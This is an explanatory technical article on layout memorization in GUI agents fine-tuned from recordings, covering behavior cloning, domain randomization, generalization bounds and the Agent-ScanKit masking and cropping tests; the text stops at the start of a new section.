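# Layout memorization in fine-tuned GUI agents and training on randomized interfaces

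## How agents learn to operate graphical interfaces from recordings

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a graphical user interface (the windows, buttons and menus on a screen) by reading the screen and clicking, typing or scrolling. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input, and fine-tune it on recordings of people or other agents doing tasks. The recordings show both what each button does and where it is, so an agent can do well on familiar screens by learning the buttons' positions and ignoring what they do. Layout memorization means choosing actions based on remembered positions or familiar arrangements instead of what the elements mean. Several research groups have looked for it in GUI agents, and some have tried to remove it by training on varied layouts, colors and whole interface versions.

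### One step, from instruction to click

In their survey *Efficient GUI Agents*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write a single step as $a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$, where $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is the current view of the interface, $m_t$ is what the agent has kept from earlier steps, and $a_t$ is the next action. The policy $\pi$ is the trained model that picks the action. The computer executes the action, the screen changes, and the cycle repeats until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps.

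For example, an agent might receive the instruction "submit the form" and a screenshot of a web expense form, 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high. A green "Submit" button near the bottom right fills the rectangle from (1040, 620) to (1160, 660). The agent outputs text such as click(1100, 640), the center of the button, and ordinary software moves the pointer there and clicks. According to *UI-Oceanus* (2026), the Qwen2.5-VL models give coordinates in pixels of the original screenshot, while the newer Qwen3-VL models use a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, which puts the button's center at about (859, 889).

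To turn "submit the form" into a click, the agent has to decide that pressing Submit is the right next move and then find the button. Finding the on-screen element that an instruction refers to is called grounding, and researchers usually score it by hit rate, the share of clicks that land inside the target's rectangle. Some systems use separate models for deciding and grounding. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) pairs a planner, which proposes an action in words, with a grounding model, which takes the screenshot and the proposal and returns only an (x, y) pair. Other agents do both in one network.

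Many agents read an accessibility tree instead of a screenshot. The tree is a text description of the elements on the screen, like the one screen readers for blind users rely on. In Zhou, Xu and colleagues' *WebArena* (2023), a set of working websites for testing agents, each element is listed in the tree as a number followed by its role (link, button), text and properties. An agent that meets the entry "[1582] Add to Cart" presses the button by writing "click [1582]". On the expense form, the entry might be "[27] button Submit" and the action "click [27]". The agent picks an element from the list without using its pixel position. The tree thus separates what an element is from where the browser draws it, an advantage that *Tactile* (2026) also stresses for desktop programs.

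The separation is incomplete because the numbers follow the order of elements in the tree. A page with new elements can give Submit a different number, and an agent could still learn a rule such as "the last button in the list". Bai and colleagues describe trees as compact but often incomplete, noisy or inconsistent with what the screen shows, while screenshots keep the rendered picture but lose the structure. Many recent agents therefore work from screenshots, and layout memorization matters most for them because they answer with a position on the screen.

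### Training on demonstrations

A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of screens and the actions taken on them, stored with the instruction that prompted it. *UI-Mate* (Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, 2026) represents it as $\tau = (x, o_1, y_1, \dots, o_T, y_T)$, where $x$ is the instruction, $o_t$ is the screenshot at step $t$, and $y_t$ is the agent's response, which contains its reasoning and action. Some demonstrations come from people. The video part of *CUA-Suite* (2026), for example, contains roughly 55 hours of experts performing about 10,000 tasks in 87 professional desktop applications. Other demonstrations come from agents' successful runs, which developers filter and reuse.

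A recording shows the interface as it looked on the day it was made, with one version of the program, one window size and one color theme. Collections of recordings are also unbalanced. Tencent's team observes that they contain too many short tasks within a single application, because these are easy to produce, and that training on them encourages narrow patterns of execution.

Behavior cloning is the most direct use of these recordings. For each recorded screen, the model receives the instruction and the screen and produces an output. Training compares that output with the recorded action and adjusts the weights to make the recorded action more probable. Behavior cloning is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on inputs paired with correct answers. In grounding work, the pairs are often single screenshots with a description of one element and its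 location, without any surrounding task. Developers can also place a demonstration in the prompt of a general model, as *Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface* (2025) notes. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can use the demonstration only while it is in the prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning for grounding usually teaches the model to output the exact center of the target. Savarese and colleagues argue that this misrepresents the task. A click at (1060, 630) would submit the expense form, but training penalizes it because the recorded answer was (1100, 640).

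Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computation in a large model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 LoRA trains two matrices with about 65,000 weights in total. A lower rank reduces the computation needed for training but also limits what the training can change. When a LoRA run fails to teach an agent something, the cause may be the low rank rather than the training examples.

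Reinforcement learning with a click reward drops the single correct answer. The version that Savarese and colleagues use asks the model for several clicks on the same screenshot and instruction, and gives each one a reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the click lands inside the target's rectangle} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each click's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one click out of four hits Submit, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 become about +1.73 for the hit and −0.58 for each miss, and the update makes the hit more likely and the misses less likely. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) keeps this hit-or-miss reward and adds a second one for drawing the target's outline accurately. For whole tasks, the reward can come at the end, as when Tencent's team runs a program that inspects the computer's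 final state and returns success or failure.

Developers often combine these methods. *Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a common sequence of extra pretraining to improve perception, supervised fine-tuning to imitate behavior, and reinforcement learning to help the agent generalize. But neither the recorded click nor the click reward shows why a click was right. A model that reads the word "Submit" and a model that has learned to aim for the lower right corner get the same credit on every screen where the button is in that corner.

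### What an agent can memorize

Cheng and colleagues suspected that agents exploit regularities in layout, such as "confirm buttons usually appear at the bottom-right". A position shortcut like this works on the training screens but fails when the layout changes. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) describe a related confusion, based on appearance as well as position, that they call the white rectangle problem. A model that scores well on a standard grounding test can mistake the formula bar in Google Sheets for the browser's search bar, since both are white rectangles near the top of the screen.

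The two can differ, for example after a redesign of the expense form. Suppose the new version moves Submit from the bottom right to a bar at the top of the page, changes it from green to blue, and adds a green "Save draft" button at the bottom left, under the last field.

An agent that has memorized a pixel position still clicks (1100, 640) after the layout changes. That spot is now blank, so nothing happens. If the designers had put "Delete" there, the click would have deleted the form.

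An agent that has memorized a button's look or place in the layout, such as a green rectangle below the last field, clicks "Save draft" if a redesign gives that button the same look and place. It could still find the right button if the redesign only shifted the whole form a few hundred pixels to the left. A test that only recolors a page cannot expose an agent that has memorized a pixel position, because the old coordinates still work.

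An agent can also memorize the order of steps, a borderline case of layout memorization because it concerns routine more than place. Suppose every demonstration fills in the fields and then presses Submit, and a redesign moves that button to a separate review page. An agent with a fixed routine tries to press Submit right after the last field, on a screen that offers only "Review". It can fail even if it would recognize the new blue button, because it has not reached the page where the button is. An agent that reads the accessibility tree is unaffected by changes in color and pixel position, but it can learn a fixed routine as easily as any other agent.

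Real software changes in both ways. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGNET*, distinguish appearance drift in mobile apps, such as the replacement of Twitter's icon with X's, from workflow drift, such as a new route through the menus for changing the currency to US dollars. In both cases the elements' functions and the user's goal stay the same. Their agent therefore has two stores, one linking an element's appearance to its function and one holding sequences of steps for each kind of task. Tencent's team addressed the problem of fixed routines in demonstrations supplied in the prompt. Their system turns a demonstration into written subtasks without pixel coordinates, and their training set includes cases where the demonstration does not match the live screen, so that the model learns to follow the screen.

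Knowing where controls usually appear is useful. People save time by looking for a search box near the top of a page and for "OK" near the end of a dialog, and an agent can use typical positions to decide unclear cases, such as a choice between two unlabeled icons. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) reports that 15 of 19 models did better on targets to the left than to the right, and tentatively attributes this to the many controls that Western interfaces place on the left. That pattern alone doesn't show whether a model has a useful expectation or a harmful memory. The difference appears when a target isn't in its usual place. A person who finds no button in the usual corner looks elsewhere, and an agent that uses its expectation in the same way will find the moved button, perhaps a little less reliably. In layout memorization, the agent acts on the remembered position even though the screen plainly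 shows the target somewhere else.

A fall in accuracy after a redesign does not by itself prove memorization, because the new screen may simply be harder. At 70% zoom, a Submit button shrinks from 120 by 40 pixels to 84 by 28. An agent that has memorized nothing and reads the label correctly, but clicks 17 pixels too low, hits the original button, whose lower edge is 20 pixels from its center, and misses the smaller one, whose edge is 14 pixels away. A blue button on a blue bar may also be hard to see, a second button with a similar label may make the instruction ambiguous, and a model may handle any unfamiliar image a little worse than those it trained on. Where the wrong clicks land is more informative than how many there are. If they cluster where the target used to be, as Wang and colleagues observed on some of their zoomed pages, memorized position is a much better explanation than poor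 perception.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization means varying features of the training environment that are irrelevant to the task, so that a model cannot rely on them. The method comes from robotics, where training in simulation is easy but simulated images look little like real camera images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table. They gave every training image random and often garish textures, lights, camera angles and stray objects instead of making the simulator more realistic. They reasoned that with enough variety the real world would look like one more variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters on average, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials. When they left stray objects out of the training images,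 the average error on real scenes with such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters. The network also commonly got stuck on something like a position rule, predicting the center of the table for every object although the simulator placed the objects at random. A lower learning rate helped to avoid this. Tobin and colleagues credit earlier work, including a drone controller that Sadeghi and Levine trained in varied simulated scenes. Later robotics projects used the method for tasks as delicate as turning an object in a robot hand, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) recounts. Wang and colleagues compare training GUI agents on fixed screenshots to training on a single simulator skin. For the expense form, randomization would mean that Submit changes place and color from one training screen to the next while the instruction stays the same and the correct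 click moves with the button.

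## Why imitation can reward remembering positions, and what randomization should change

The loss in behavior cloning measures how far the model's probability for the recorded answer falls short of 1. *SE-GA* (2026), which describes a GUI agent with a memory, writes the loss out token by token, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a few digits. Without the memory, the loss is

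$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(g,o,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid g, o, y_{<j})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the recorded demonstrations, $g$ for the goal, $o$ for the screen, and $y$ for the recorded response with its tokens $y_j$. A recorded token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. A probability of one half adds 0.69, and a probability of 5% adds 3.0.

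### Two rules with the same loss

Suppose every recording of the expense form shows Submit centered at (1100, 640). One model follows a position rule and outputs click(1100, 640) whatever is on the screen. Another follows a meaning rule, finding the element labeled "Submit" and outputting its center. Both give probability 1 to the recorded click on every training screen, so both have a loss of 0. Training changes the weights only while a change lowers the loss, so even ten thousand more recordings of the same form would not move either model to the other rule.

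The position rule will probably win at least some of the time. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, as Xing, Luo and colleagues note in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), and a fixed answer is a very simple pattern. The way agents produce clicks may add to the problem. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) points out that most training methods have the model output the coordinates as text in one step, so it may never learn a firm link between the numbers and the places on the screen. The model can memorize "1100, 640" without learning that link.

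A model can also rely on a shortcut even when the intended rule would be easy to learn. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analyzed linear classifiers on easy tasks and traced this behavior to geometric and statistical skews that a misleading correlation creates in the training data. However, developers rarely train a model from scratch. A pretrained vision-language model can often find a button labeled "Submit" before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning need not destroy that ability, so the loss allows the model to memorize positions but does not force it to.

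### How much variation removes the advantage

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 recordings of the form and can choose where Submit appears in each. The table compares the two rules by the lowest loss a model can reach if it ignores the label, treating each click as a single prediction. The model reaches that loss by giving each position a probability equal to its share of the recordings.

| Position of Submit in the 1,000 recordings | Position rule right | Meaning rule right | Lowest loss without reading the label |
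|---|---|---|---|
| Always bottom right | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Evenly over four positions | 25% | 100% | 1.39 |
| 800 bottom right, 200 evenly over the four | 85% | 100% | 0.59 |

In the mixed collection, 50 of the 200 varied screens also have Submit at the bottom right, which makes 850 in all. Learning to read the label therefore raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, against 75 when every screen varies. The difference is smaller when measured by the loss (0.59 against 1.39), because the logarithm weights confident mistakes heavily, but by either measure most of the incentive to read the label is gone. Using twenty positions instead of four lowers the position rule's accuracy on the mixed collection only from 85% to 81%, while varying half of the screens over four positions lowers it to 62.5%.

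Reinforcement learning with a click reward can be even less sensitive to weak randomization. The version described earlier samples several clicks on the same screen and subtracts their average reward. If the model sends every click to the usual corner, it misses every time on the other 150 screens. All the rewards are then 0, equal to their average, so the update is zero. The model learns from such a screen only if one of its sampled clicks happens to land on the moved button.

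### The randomized objective

Randomized training replaces each recorded screen with many altered ones and minimizes the average loss over them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(g,s,e)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim P}\Big[-\log \pi_\theta\big(c(\phi(s),e)\;\big|\;g,\phi(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is a recorded screen, $e$ is the target element, $\phi$ is an alteration drawn from a distribution $P$ that the developer chooses, and $c(\phi(s),e)$ is the center of the target on the altered screen. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* uses the same kind of average for reinforcement learning, where the aim is to maximize mean reward over environments drawn from a set.

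The function $c$ matters as much as the sampling. If a script moves Submit to the top of the page but keeps the recorded answer (1100, 640), only the position rule fits the new example, so randomization strengthens the memorization it is meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a program that renders an archived web page in a browser, restyles or rescales it, locates the target's rectangle again, writes the instructions, and then takes the screenshot. Writing the instructions after changing the page also prevents errors in ones such as "click the button above 'Email'", which a shuffle can make false.

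Colors and positions call for different lessons, a distinction that theory on visual randomization helps to make exact. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, consider alterations that change what an agent sees and nothing else, so that the right action stays the same. They train on one version of the environment and add a penalty to the usual loss:

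$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_\phi\,\lVert f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(\phi(s))\rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network's internal representation of a screen and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. This suits theme augmentation, since a blue Submit button and a green one in the same place need the same click. For layout shuffling it would be a mistake in an agent that answers in pixels. Pushing the representations of a button at the top and a button at the bottom right together would remove the information the agent needs to click in two different places. With a shuffled layout, the choice of element should stay fixed while the click follows the element.

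### Conditions for success

Randomization can help only with changes that the variants resemble. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* explicitly assumes that the real environment is one of the simulated ones. Under this and some further conditions, the reward lost over $H$ steps, compared with the best policy for the real environment, grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$ or more slowly, while the worst possible loss grows as $H$. One of the conditions is that an agent can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected number of steps. Without it, the loss can again grow in proportion to $H$. A robot arm can usually return to where it was, but a GUI agent often can't go back after pressing "Delete".

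Randomizing over more environments weakens the known guarantee for uniform sampling. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the guarantee worsens as $N^3 \log N$, where $N$ is the number of candidate simulators, so going from 10 candidates to 20 makes it about ten times weaker. The paper studies fitting the sampling distribution to data from the real environment instead. For interfaces, a developer might sample redesigns like those that real sites have gone through, rather than every arrangement a script can produce.

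The variation must also be independent of the task. Xing and colleagues studied this in robots trained by imitation. They separate factors that determine the right action, such as an object's position, from factors that don't, such as the camera's viewpoint, and locate shortcut learning in training data where the two go together. Their measure is normalized mutual information, which is 0 when one factor reveals nothing about the other and 1 when each fixes the other. For two separately collected sets of data that share no values of either factor, it equals

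$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety within the sets, the sum of four entropies in bits. Imagine recordings from two programs, each with one color theme and one place for Submit. Then $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$, and the theme alone tells a model where to click. If each program appears in four themes and four layouts of its own, in every combination, $C$ is 8 and $\bar{I}$ is still one third, because the theme gives away the program and the program narrows down the position. Showing both programs in the same four themes brings it to 0.

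In one of their simulations, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. The robot model's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. With a real arm, they fine-tuned a model on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera, and it succeeded in 20% of trials with the cameras swapped. Adding demonstrations of a third object filmed from both cameras raised this to 75%. Generating synthetic images of each task from the other camera raised it to 55%. A GUI randomizer that gives each website one fixed theme, or each recording one fixed variant, risks the same failure as the ten-viewpoint simulation.

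Altering an interface should not change the task. Shuffling the buttons at the bottom of a form is harmless, but shuffling search results changes which result "open the first result" refers to. Wang and colleagues reviewed each test item by hand and kept it only if all four variants had a correct and centered target rectangle, realistic text, a plausible appearance and an instruction that matched a single element. They filtered the much larger set of training pages with another grounding model.

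The last condition is that the trainable weights have enough capacity to learn from randomized layouts. Wang and colleagues attribute their failed attempt to fine-tune on altered pages to the limited capacity of a rank-8 LoRA, which trained 0.042% of the weights. But Xing and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune a large pretrained robot model in simulation, and the model stopped relying on the viewpoint shortcut once each set of data was varied enough. That doesn't show LoRA is enough for GUI agents, whose shortcuts may be harder to replace.

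### Learning the randomizer instead of the interface

A model can satisfy the randomized objective without learning what the buttons mean. Suppose a script moves only the Submit button. The moved button may overlap a border, sit a few pixels off the grid, or leave a gap where it used to be. The model can then learn to click whatever looks out of place, which works on almost every training variant but is useless on a professional redesign, where everything lines up. Choosing from a fixed set of layouts allows another shortcut. If there are four layouts and each always has its own page header, the model can memorize the four button positions and use the header to choose among them.

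Slaoui and colleagues found something similar with plain colors. They trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart while the background color changed at random. When the colors covered an eighth of the possible range, the agent learned more slowly than one trained on a white background. When they covered half of the range, it also performed worse, and its scores varied widely between colors. Slaoui and colleagues took this as a sign that it had learned different policies for different backgrounds. The agent trained with their penalty did well across the colors. In a car-racing game with every background color allowed, the agent trained on random colors without the penalty failed to learn at all.

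Adapting to the variant is sometimes the right behavior. A robot hand that can tell whether an object is slippery should adjust its grip, and *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* stresses that policies need memory for this reason. But a screen's color theme gives an agent no reason to choose a different button. Because artifacts come from the script, testing on new interfaces from the same script cannot reveal them. Detecting them requires an interface that was kept out of training and that someone else designed or a different method produced.

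### A mathematical case for training on several versions

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gives a general argument for training on more than one version of a site. Its benchmark contains an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions, most of them modeled on successive eras of web design. The trained agents read the accessibility tree, so the relevant habits involve the order of elements and the route through a site more than pixel positions. In Appendix E, a teacher agent supplies $M$ training examples on each of $k$ versions. $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{tr}}(\theta)$ is the average behavior-cloning loss on those examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{P}}(\theta)$ is the expected loss on a new version drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{P}$.

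They assume that the training versions are independent draws from $\mathcal{P}$, that the examples are independent of one another, that the loss lies between 0 and a constant $B$, and that the set $\Theta$ of possible models is finite. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in $\Theta$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{P}}(\theta) \le \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{tr}}(\theta) + B\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{2kM}} + B\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{2k}}, \qquad \Lambda = \log\frac{4|\Theta|}{\delta}$$

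More examples of any kind shrink the term containing $kM$, which covers chance variation within versions, but only more versions shrink the last term, which covers variation across versions. Recording one version a thousand times therefore doesn't reduce the last term. For a particular future version $u$, Ishmam and Marino prove that the loss is at most the loss on any training version $v$ plus the discrepancy between $u$ and $v$, and they use the $v$ that makes this sum smallest. The discrepancy is the largest difference in loss between the two versions for any model in $\Theta$.

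Ishmam and Marino checked the results in Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs, so any doubts concern the assumptions and the fit with experiments. The bounds are very loose, however. A model with 4 billion weights stored in 16 bits each has $\log|\Theta| \approx 4.4 \times 10^{10}$. The across-version term is then about 149,000 times $B$ for one version and 67,000 times $B$ for five, although the loss can never exceed $B$. Bringing the term below $B$ would take about 22 billion versions. Ishmam and Marino acknowledge that their assumptions hold "only with very large constants". Five versions could work worse than one without violating the bounds, so the theorem suggests why variety might help but doesn't prove that it does.

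The discrepancy has a similar weakness. Because it takes the worst case over all models, a model that has memorized the old version and fails on the new one makes it large, however the trained agent behaves. The assumption of independent draws is also doubtful, as Ishmam and Marino acknowledge, because historical versions form a sequence. A developer who generates versions by script has independent draws, but from the script's distribution, so the guarantee covers other versions from the script and not the company's next redesign.

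Ishmam and Marino interpret their results as supporting their predictions, but their comparisons test the theory less directly than it needs. If discrepancy grows with the distance between versions, an agent trained on the oldest version should do steadily worse on later ones. One of their three models did, with its success rate falling from 23.0% on version 1 to 9.7% on version 5. The other two recovered somewhat on version 4, one of them rising from 12.0% to 17.8%, before falling again.

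To support the prediction that extra examples of one version stop helping, they point to a curve that flattens for single-version training and keeps rising for training on all six. They acknowledge that the two groups learned from different kinds of recorded responses. They also scored both groups on version 6, which both had seen in training, so the curve doesn't measure performance on an unseen version.

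Ishmam and Marino's best evidence is that agents trained on versions 1 to 5 beat agents trained on version 1 or version 5 alone when tested on the unseen version 6. However, the theorem concerns spreading a fixed number of examples over more versions, and they don't report using equal numbers. Five versions would ordinarily supply about five times as many recordings, and in their experiments success rose roughly in line with the amount of multi-version training data. They also cite a drop from 0.753 to 0.638 in the flip rate, here the share of goals that an agent achieves on some versions and fails on others. That comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether the drop came from training on several versions or from training at all. To test the theorem's central claim, an experimenter would train one agent on a single version and another on five, with the same number of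 recordings, and score both on a version that neither had seen.

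## Tests that hide the target or expose a preferred screen position

Behavior cloning can teach an agent to click by position, but only experiments can show whether a given agent does. One approach is to remove the target button and see where the agent clicks. Cheng and colleagues did this with their Agent-ScanKit tests, which they ran on 18 openly available GUI agents with 2 to 72 billion weights. The five benchmarks covered phones, websites and the Windows desktop.

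Researchers took falling scores on longer tasks and other platforms in the unaltered benchmarks as a sign that agents depend on what they saw in training. Given a written instruction for every step, the supervised 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS completed 55% of the tasks in AndroidControl and 1% of those in GUI-Odyssey, both phone benchmarks. Most of that gap follows from task length, which averages about 6.5 screens in AndroidControl and 15 in GUI-Odyssey. The agent got 89.6% of single steps right in AndroidControl and 65.3% in GUI-Odyssey. At these rates, it would finish about 49% and 0.1% of the tasks if steps fail independently. The fall in single-step accuracy could come from unfamiliar apps or harder screens as easily as from memorization.

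### What Agent-ScanKit changes and measures

The tests alter the screenshot in three ways. Masking covers the target with a 50-pixel black block. Editing erases the target and fills the gap from neighboring pixels, so the spot looks empty. The zoom test divides the screen into quadrants and enlarges the one containing the target to full size. On the expense form, this would move Submit from (1100, 640) to (920, 560) and double its width and height.

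Cheng and colleagues used only steps that the agent had already solved, with a written instruction for each. Success therefore starts at 100%, and a loss of 7.4 points means that 92.6% of the steps still succeeded. A click counts as successful if it lies within 14% of the recorded point, after both coordinates are rescaled to run from 0 to 1,000. Their second measure, visual memory consistency, is the share of clicks that stay near the original one:

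$$\text{VMC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\lVert p_i' - p_i\rVert_2 \le 50\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the agent's click on the original screen, $p_i'$ is its click on the altered screen, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A reflection score gives the share of altered screens on which the agent goes back, returns to the home screen, waits or declares the task finished.

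A drop in success means opposite things in these tests. When the target is hidden, Cheng and colleagues treat a small drop as a sign of memorization, since the agent keeps clicking the same place without seeing the target. After a crop, the target is still visible and a good agent should find it, so a large drop is the bad sign.

The table shows seven of the 11 agents tested, all with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each cell gives the drop in step success, in points, and then the share of clicks that stayed in place.

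| Agent | Target blacked out | Target painted over | Cropped to quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-8B (supervised) | 7.4 / 98.8% | 7.7 / 98.7% | 96.2 / 95.6% |
| OS-Genesis-7B (supervised) | 7.3 / 94.4% | 13.7 / 83.5% | 98.8 / 86.0% |
| Aguvis-7B (supervised) | 13.3 / 99.5% | 1.8 / 97.2% | 47.0 / 0.65% |
| UI-TARS-SFT-7B (supervised) | 34.0 / 69.7% | 33.8 / 60.9% | 36.5 / 1.43% |
| UI-TARS-DPO-7B (reinforcement) | 35.6 / 56.3% | 31.8 / 60.6% | 37.5 / 1.13% |
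| GUI-R1-7B (reinforcement) | 15.6 / 79.5% | 37.0 / 54.2% | 44.6 / 0.40% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B (reinforcement) | 49.8 / 46.0% | 36.4 / 56.0% | 42.9 / 1.31% |

OS-Genesis-8B, which learned from automatically built demonstrations, barely reacted when a black block covered its target. AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a phone agent trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning, changed the location of more than half of its clicks. It also went back, went home, waited or stopped on 18.2% of the screens with the target covered, compared with 0.12% for OS-Genesis-8B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most of these agents mainly retrieve what matches their training.

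### Reasons to click on a hidden button

An agent can locate a hidden target from its surroundings instead of from memory. On a phone keypad with the 5 blacked out, a person asked to press 5 would press the black square because it is between the 4 and the 6. Many targets in real software can be inferred in the same way, such as a field under the label "Password". An agent that reads the whole screen well could therefore get the same score as one that ignores the screen and clicks a memorized position.

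The black block may also help the agent, because it always covers the right answer and often stands out from the rest of the screen. Cheng and colleagues gave UI-TARS-SFT-7B masked screens without the step's instruction, and it still got 53.8% of steps right. With neither the screen nor the instruction, it got 15.1%. They attribute the lower figure to "absolute memory" and the higher one to a memory of the whole screen. A circle with a radius of 14% of the screen covers about 6% of its area, so 15.1% is better than random clicking, but an agent could reach it by clicking in a region where targets are common. It could reach 53.8% partly by clicking the black block. GUI-R1-7B's results fit this explanation, since it lost 15.6 points with the block and 37.0 when the target blended into the background. UI-TARS-SFT-7B's results do not, because it lost almost the same amount in both cases.

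The block can also be too small to hide the target. The masking formula covers the whole element, but the tests used a block of fixed size. A 50-pixel block over the 120-by-40-pixel Submit button would leave 35 pixels of green on each side. A search bar as wide as the phone would keep most of its outline and perhaps its text. The agent can still see part of such a target, so clicking it is correct.

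Scoring only solved steps makes the agents hard to compare. With step instructions on AndroidControl, OS-Genesis-8B located 54.0% of click targets and AgentCPM-GUI-8B located 86.5%, so the two were scored on different sets of screens. If a weak agent mostly clicks a few habitual positions, it will solve the steps whose targets happen to be at those positions. Its 98.8% would then describe the cases where habit worked and be weaker evidence about its other clicks.

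Some of the clicks counted as successes may have missed the target. On the 1,280-by-720 expense form, the 14% tolerance allows a click up to 179 pixels to the side, so clicking a "Cancel" button 150 pixels to the left of Submit would count as success. When the target was blacked out, Aguvis-7B kept 99.5% of its clicks within 50 pixels, yet its score fell by 13.3 points. A click that moves so little can become wrong only if it was already near the edge of the tolerance, unless the two measures cover different sets of steps.

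### What the crop adds

Unlike masking, the zoom test distinguishes an agent that works out the position of a hidden button from its neighbors from one that remembers the button's pixel position. If the agent uses the neighbors, its click should move when they move. On the cropped expense form, an agent with a remembered position would still click (1100, 640), which is 180 pixels to the right of the new Submit button's center and 80 below it.

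After the crop, 95.6% of OS-Genesis-8B's clicks stayed in place, and its success rate fell by 96.2 points. OS-Genesis-7B behaved almost the same way. These agents appear to associate the instruction with a usual position and click there whatever the screen shows. Their results are the best evidence in Agent-ScanKit that agents memorize positions.

The other nine agents kept between 0.36% and 5.7% of their clicks in place. Aguvis-7B kept only 0.65% in place after the crop, so it was following the screen, although it had looked like the clearest case of memorization when its targets were blacked out. It probably used the surroundings of the hidden targets to decide where to click. It may still have memorized familiar arrangements of elements, which this test would not detect because they move with the picture.

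All nine still lost between 36.5 and 62.0 points after the crop. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning about local content, but a crop also removes headings and menus that identify the screen, can cut an element in two, and doubles the size of everything left. Tests that change only the scale or the styling of a page isolate these effects better.

For steps that require typing or opening an app, Agent-ScanKit also replaced the instruction with "Click the Amazon APP". Aguvis-7B lost 6.6 points and GUI-Owl-7B, another reinforcement-trained agent, lost 97.7. Cheng and colleagues interpret a small loss as dependence on visual memory. But typed text had to match the recorded text exactly, so Aguvis-7B must have found the right words somewhere, most likely in the description of the overall task. It is sensible for an agent to ignore an instruction that contradicts the task.

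In the last group of tests, the agent received only the screen or only the instruction. With the instruction alone, UI-TARS-SFT-7B scored 99.2 out of 100 on waiting steps and 98.5 on declaring a task finished, compared with 68.1 and 49.7 with the screen alone. Cheng and colleagues call this an action shortcut. It is a fault if the agent would stop regardless of what the screen showed, but an agent instructed to wait has little reason to look at the screen. These results concern routines more than screen positions.

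### Supervised and reinforcement-trained agents

The five agents trained with reinforcement learning seem less tied to old positions than the six supervised agents. With targets blacked out, they kept 58% of their clicks in place on average, compared with 78% for the supervised agents. After the crop, they lost 44.1 points, while the supervised agents lost 63.5. Cheng and colleagues say reinforcement learning, particularly in agents that write out their reasoning, weakens the bias toward remembered positions and makes agents more likely to stop or go back.

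Most of the difference between the supervised and reinforcement-trained groups after the crop comes from the two OS-Genesis agents. Without them, the supervised group lost 46.5 points, close to the reinforcement-trained group's loss. The groups also differ in foundation model, training data and use of written reasoning, so their averages don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

The two 7-billion-weight UI-TARS agents provide a closer comparison, since both build on Qwen2-VL-7B and had extra pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. One also had direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and which Cheng and colleagues group with reinforcement learning. This agent kept fewer clicks in place when the target was blacked out (56.3% against 69.7%), but the two agents' results were nearly identical when the target was painted over and after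 the crop. Reinforcement learning with a click reward is a different method, and its effect on grounding would have to be tested separately.

Stopping more often is not always an improvement. AgentCPM-GUI-8B went back, went home, waited or stopped on 13.7% of the cropped screens, even though the target was visible and larger than before. Cheng and colleagues call this over-reflection.

### Fine-tuning or the foundation model

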